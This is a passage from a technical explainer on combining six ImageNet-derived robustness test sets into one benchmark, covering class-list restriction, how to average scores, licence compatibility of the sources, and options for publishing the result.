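|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 113 | 0.9% | 31.9% |

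A single random guess is correct less than 1% of the time with any of the three lists. If a shorter list raises a model's score by much more than one percentage point, it does so by removing wrong answers the model would otherwise choose.

Guo measured this effect by applying ImageNet-A's selection rule to the 10,000 validation images of its 200 classes. The rule kept 6.9% of the images when ResNet-50 could answer with any of 1,000 classes. Limiting the network to the 200 classes reduced this to 2.3%, removing two thirds of the apparent failures.

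Any comparison with ordinary images should restrict answers to the same list of classes. Zimmerli and colleagues restrict answers to 200 classes both on ImageNet-R and on the ordinary validation images of those classes. If they had restricted only the ImageNet-R answers, the drop in accuracy would have looked too small.

Allowing all 1,000 classes for every test set would let the model choose from the same options for every picture, but it would also bring back the easily confused classes that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A leave out. For the six-set benchmark, the better default is to use each set's own class list, which also keeps the scores comparable with most published ones. The tester then has to know which set each picture came from. A test that shuffles all the pictures together without identifying their source needs the full list, because choosing a list by source would give the model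 extra information about each picture.

### Two averages, two winners

The builder can average over all images or over the six datasets. If dataset i has n(i) images and the model's accuracy on it is a(i), the two averages are

mean over images = [n(1)·a(1) + … + n(6)·a(6)] / [n(1) + … + n(6)]

mean over datasets = [a(1) + … + a(6)] / 6

The accuracies in this table are invented. Model A is slightly better on corruptions, and Model B is better on everything else.

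| Set | Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 70% | 72% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 40% | 75% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10% | 60% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 30% | 55% |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 35% | 60% |
| ImageNet-C | 3,750,000 | 60% | 55% |
| **Mean over images** | | **59.3%** | **55.2%** |
| **Mean over datasets** | | **40.8%** | **62.8%** |

Model A scores 4 points higher on one average and 22 points lower on the other. ImageNet-C supplies 97% of the images, so the mean over images is almost the same as the ImageNet-C score. If Model A improved from 10% to 100% on ImageNet-A, its mean over images would rise by less than 0.2 points. ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images also contain less information than 3.75 million different photographs would, because they are 75 altered versions of each of 50,000 photographs.

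Using a random sample of 10,000 ImageNet-C images would save computing time, and the ImageNet-C score would have a standard error of at most half a percentage point, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But the test sets would still have unequal influence on the mean. ImageNet-Sketch would have the most, because it would supply 40% of all the images.

The mean over datasets is the better summary here, but it also involves a choice of weights. One ImageNet-A photograph counts as much as 500 ImageNet-C images. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both test renditions, so renditions make up a third of the score.

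A builder can avoid overweighting one kind of test by averaging first within groups of similar tests and then across the groups. Zimmerli and colleagues do this with six groups of altered images. For each alteration, they report the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong. For one CLIP model, the overall figure is 27.1%. A plain average of the same 24 results would be 30.8%, because seven of them come from one family of geometric masks and only one from ImageNet-R.

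Averaging losses of this kind raises another difficulty. Every ImageNet-C image has a clean original, so a tester can count exactly which correct answers the corruption spoiled. A cartoon in ImageNet-R has no photographic original. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore estimate its loss from two separate sets of images:

estimated loss = (ordinary accuracy − shifted accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

On 19 alterations for which both versions of each image were available, the estimated loss was too low by 3.1 percentage points on average. Models classified some images correctly only after the alteration, which offset part of the loss. An average that mixes exact losses for ImageNet-C with estimated ones for ImageNet-R therefore makes the renditions look slightly easier than they are.

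### Potpourri: one stream of mixed images

If a model uses test-time adaptation, the images it has already seen affect its later answers, so mixing test sets can change its answers to individual images as well as its average score. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built the Potpourri benchmark in *MoETTA* to test adaptation on mixed shifts. It combines ImageNet-C at severity 5 with ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. A second version, Potpourri+, adds the ordinary ImageNet validation images to check whether a model forgets how to classify them.

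Adapting a model to different shifts can change its parameters in different directions. Fan and colleagues adapted a model separately to each of the 15 corruptions and compared the resulting parameter changes. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 would mean all the changes pointed the same way. They also cite an earlier method whose accuracy was 71.3% with one corruption at a time but 65.9% with the corruptions mixed. Their own method keeps several alternative sets of normalisation parameters and learns to choose one for each image.

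Mixed batches are therefore a useful test of adaptation, but Potpourri's scoring hides much of what the added images contribute. Accuracy is a mean over all images, and ImageNet-C supplies 750,000 of the 838,389. Without adaptation, a standard vision transformer scored 55.5% on ImageNet-C alone and 54.2% on Potpourri, which looks like a small difference. The two scores imply its accuracy on the three added sets together:

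(0.5418 × 838,389 − 0.5552 × 750,000) / 88,389 = 0.428

The model correctly classified about 43% of the renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A photographs, almost 13 percentage points below its ImageNet-C score. The same calculation for Potpourri+ gives 85% on the ordinary validation images, which is plausible for this model.

This calculation does not work for adapted models, because adding the other images may have changed their accuracy on ImageNet-C. The new method scored 65.1% on Potpourri and the best competing method 63.0%, but the overall scores do not show which of the four sets produced the gain. Reporting the accuracy on each set within the same mixed stream would show this without changing the test.

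### ODP-Bench: separate scores

Yu and colleagues keep their 29 test sets separate. Their benchmark evaluates ten methods for predicting how well a model will do on new images without using labels. For each test set, they compare a method's ranking of many models with the true ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. They call a method effective on a set if the correlation is above 0.7.

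Separate scores let readers check Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The CIFAR-10-C results support it, with nine of the ten methods effective. On ImageNet-C, however, only four were effective, compared with five each on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, four each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and one on ImageNet-A. The contrast between synthetic and natural shifts is therefore much weaker for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. A single average over all the corrupted sets would have hidden this difference.

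Yu and colleagues also average the ten methods' correlations on each set, and one method distorts that average. Its scores tend to fall as accuracy rises, so it orders the models quite well but backwards, with a correlation of −0.83 on CIFAR-10-C. Reversing its sign would raise the average for that set from 0.75 to 0.91. Before averaging, a builder should check that a higher number means the same thing in every column. Averaging accuracies with ImageNet-C error rates would cause the same problem.

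The name of a set does not always identify the images used, either. Both teams use ImageNet-C at severity 5, but Fan and colleagues include the standard 15 corruptions (750,000 images), while Yu and colleagues list 19, which would make 950,000.

### What the merged set may allow

The table applies the stated terms of the six sources to five possible uses of the finished benchmark. ImageNet's access contract has its own row because ImageNet-C consists of altered ImageNet photographs.

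| Source and stated terms | Copy for testing | Alter | Host openly | Use commercially | Tune a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (MIT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ImageNet-R (MIT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ImageNet-A (MIT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ImageNet-Sketch (MIT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ImageNet-C (Apache 2.0 or CC BY 4.0) | Yes | Yes, if marked | Yes, with notices | Yes | Yes |
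| ImageNet photographs underneath (access contract) | Non-commercial research and education | Probably, for the same purposes | No, only for people who accept the terms | No | For the same purposes |
| ObjectNet (CC BY 4.0 with two extra clauses) | Yes | Yes, with credit | Yes, with credit and red border | Yes | No |
| **Merged set, on a cautious reading** | **Non-commercial research and education** | **Probably, for the same purposes, with credit** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

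The last row takes the strictest answer in each column, so it is stricter than any single source. For example, ImageNet forbids commercial use but lets researchers train models, while ObjectNet allows commercial use but forbids tuning. Someone who uses the whole collection for one purpose has to satisfy both, so the merged set allows neither commercial use nor tuning. This also rules out test-time adaptation that updates a model's parameters, unless the tester leaves out ObjectNet, as Potpourri does.

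The cautious reading of the licences assumes that ImageNet's contract covers the corrupted copies of its images, which is debatable. It also assumes that the MIT licences are valid, although the photographers and artists may not have given permission.

Choosing different sources can produce a more permissive benchmark. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) describes a speech dataset whose makers wanted to allow commercial use, so they kept only recordings under CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 (which waives the owner's rights as far as the law allows). They released the whole dataset under CC BY-SA, the strictest of the three.

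A company could run the ImageNet-C code on ObjectNet pictures and then test a product on both the originals and the foggy or noisy versions, as long as it followed ObjectNet's terms.

### When the parts can keep their own terms

A merged benchmark can carry several licences. If the builder leaves the pictures unaltered and keeps each source in its own folder, the result is a collection, and under Creative Commons licences each work in a collection keeps its own licence. A share-alike condition applies only to altered versions of a work. The builder can license the new parts, such as the class mapping and the scoring code, separately. A user who cannot accept ImageNet's terms can then delete the folder they cover and test on the other five sets, but should not report the result as a score on the full benchmark.

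When one picture combines two sources, the builder can no longer apply each source's licence terms separately. Suppose a builder cuts a dog from a CC BY-SA photograph and pastes it onto a beach from a CC BY-NC-SA photograph. The first licence requires the builder to share the new picture on terms that allow commercial use, while the second forbids commercial use. The builder cannot satisfy both, and would need permission from at least one of the photographers to publish the composite. A resized or blurred copy of a single photograph is subject only to that photograph's terms.

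Wu and colleagues reviewed 238 papers from a machine-learning conference's dataset track and found that 57% used existing datasets or other outside data. Dataset makers license combined data in different ways. One team combined medical scans from earlier datasets and kept their original licences. Another gathered videos, wiki pages and forum posts about the game *Minecraft* and put new licences on the combined data, although each source had its own terms. Keeping the original licences is safer, because a new licence cannot remove conditions that other people set.

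ImageNet-Hard is labelled MIT, but much of the set comes with stricter terms. When Guo compared small versions of its images with the ImageNet validation set, he found 4,551 unchanged ImageNet photographs and 1,095 corrupted ones. The unchanged photographs make up at least 41% of the benchmark, and users can download them there without accepting ImageNet's contract. The set also includes ObjectNet pictures, so anyone who follows all the source terms has to treat the whole set as non-commercial and not tune models on any of it.

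Guo had to compare thumbnails to find each picture's original. A merged set should record the source and original file name of every image, so that users can look up its licence terms and makers can pass on corrected labels.

### Tracing licences at scale

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, applied the strictest-term rule to thousands of datasets. The team, from LG AI Research, started with 3,612 datasets, most of them the most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face. A program built on a language model then worked through each one:

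1. It searched the web for the dataset's licence and for the datasets, websites, software and AI models used to make it.
2. It repeated the search for each of those sources, then for their sources, until it found no more. The longest chain had 16 links.
3. It scored every item from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest) on criteria such as the right to alter the data and the presence of personal information.
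4. It combined the scores into a rating, first for the dataset's own terms and then for the dataset together with all its sources.

For the combined rating, the program takes the worst score on each criterion. If R(c, d) is the score of item d on criterion c, and w(c) is the weight of that criterion, the total is

combined score = sum over c of w(c) × [the lowest R(c, d) among the dataset and all its sources]

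A merged benchmark can be rated lower than any of its sources because it takes the lowest score on each criterion. For example, in a simplified rating with two equally weighted criteria, if ImageNet scores 1 for commercial use and 5 for tuning, and ObjectNet scores 5 and 1, each averages 3, but the merged set averages 1.

Kim and colleagues checked 2,852 datasets whose own terms seemed to permit commercial use and found that only 605 (21%) still did when the terms of their sources were included. UltraFeedback, a text dataset with an MIT licence, was one that failed. It draws, directly or through other datasets, on pages collected from the web and output from GPT-4, and the researchers' program rated the combination unsuitable even for internal research.

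Kim and colleagues also examined 25,266 direct links between a dataset and one of its sources, and found 9,905 in which redistribution seemed to break the source's terms. In 8,268 of these, the terms did not permit redistribution at all. In the other 1,637, they permitted it only on conditions, such as share-alike, that the new dataset did not meet.

In the paper's breakdown, the program found at least one source for all 2,852 items, so the 21% does not describe datasets that people made entirely from their own material. The program found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items it examined. A missing licence is a problem for a cautious company, but it does not prove that anyone broke the law. The ratings also concern training AI models, where generated output can resemble the original data, and this risk is lower when testing a classifier.

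The program was more accurate than lawyers at finding the documents. Kim and colleagues compared its answers with a reference list that five legal experts had agreed on for 216 datasets. For each dataset, they divided the number of sources that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. The program averaged 81% and individual lawyers 64%. For licence terms, the figures were 96% and 88%. The program took 53 seconds and cost about $0.29 per dataset, while a lawyer took 40 minutes and cost $207.

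These results measure how well the program finds sources and terms, not whether its legal ratings are right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors also add up along a chain. If the program had a 96% chance of finding the right terms for each source, and its errors were independent, it would get all of ten sources right only about two thirds of the time. One wrongly low score is enough to lower the combined rating, and a missed source can leave it too high. For a benchmark with six known sources, a person can check the program's findings in an afternoon.

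### Ways to publish the benchmark

A builder can share a merged benchmark without handing out all its pictures. The main options are:

| What the builder publishes | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted copy of all images | Everyone gets the same files immediately | The builder redistributes every picture and needs permission to do so |
| Access-gated copy | Users accept the terms first | The builder still redistributes the pictures |
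| Download script | Users get each set from its own source | Links and software can stop working |
| Image identifiers only | A small file with no pictures in it | Useful only to people who can obtain the sets |
| Results only | No pictures change hands | Nobody can test a new model |

Hosted copies are convenient and common. Among the papers Wu and colleagues reviewed, the most common hosts were the dataset makers' own websites (44 papers), Zenodo (34), GitHub (33) and Google Drive (32). Personal websites and cloud drives usually keep no record of versions, so users may not notice that a file has changed.

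**Access gates** range from a click, as for the resized ObjectNet copy, to a manual review, which 20 of the papers used. But a gate does not give the builder permission to redistribute images. A builder should get ImageNet's agreement before redistributing its photographs, and the photographers' rights would still be a separate issue.

A **download script** leaves distribution to the original hosts. It downloads the six sets, or prompts the user to download those whose sites require an agreement, then arranges the files and adds the class mapping. Links to individual web pictures, like those in LAION-5B, stop working when owners delete the pictures, so two people who run the same script a year apart may test on different images. Links to whole archived datasets are more stable.

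A script can also make altered images on the user's computer. *RFC*, an anonymous post on Hugging Face's forum, discusses this option for a benchmark of slightly changed ImageNet pictures and lists several drawbacks: users need time and computing power, random steps may give different results, and a software update may change the output. A *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can reveal such a change but cannot undo it.

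The post also suggests publishing only the difference between the original and the altered picture. If x is the original and n is random noise, the builder publishes n, and a user who already has x computes

x′ = x + n

The noise does not depend on the photograph, so n reveals nothing about it. This doesn't work for every corruption. Subtracting a photograph from its blurred copy leaves the edges of the objects, which can be enough to recognise the scene. The post describes a similar problem with adversarial examples, whose tiny changes depend on the picture, and suggests using the original picture as the key to encrypt the differences. The post cites no legal authority for any of this, so it offers technical ideas rather than legal advice.

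A merged benchmark can be released as **identifiers** alone when users already have the images. A text file can list each picture's source, file name, accepted classes and permitted answers. Guo plans to release his corrections to ImageNet-Hard this way, with an audit tool, a script and files of results for individual images, but no pictures. Users must request ReImageNet, the relabelled validation set, from its makers. The script will then use it to rebuild the corrected answers for 5,464 images, so Guo does not need to redistribute ReImageNet's labels either.

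Results are most useful when they include the model's answer for every image. Other researchers can then calculate a different average, use corrected labels or leave out a test set whose licence terms they cannot meet. To change the list of classes the model can choose from, they also need its probabilities for all the classes. Yu and colleagues go further and release 1,444 trained models, with links to the test sets, so that others can run new experiments without repeating the training.

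The best combination for the six-set benchmark is a download script with hashes, a file of identifiers and accepted classes, and the predictions of a few reference models. The script should download ImageNet-C from its Zenodo archive rather than recompute the corruptions. It should report six separate accuracies before any average, and turn off parameter updates for ObjectNet.
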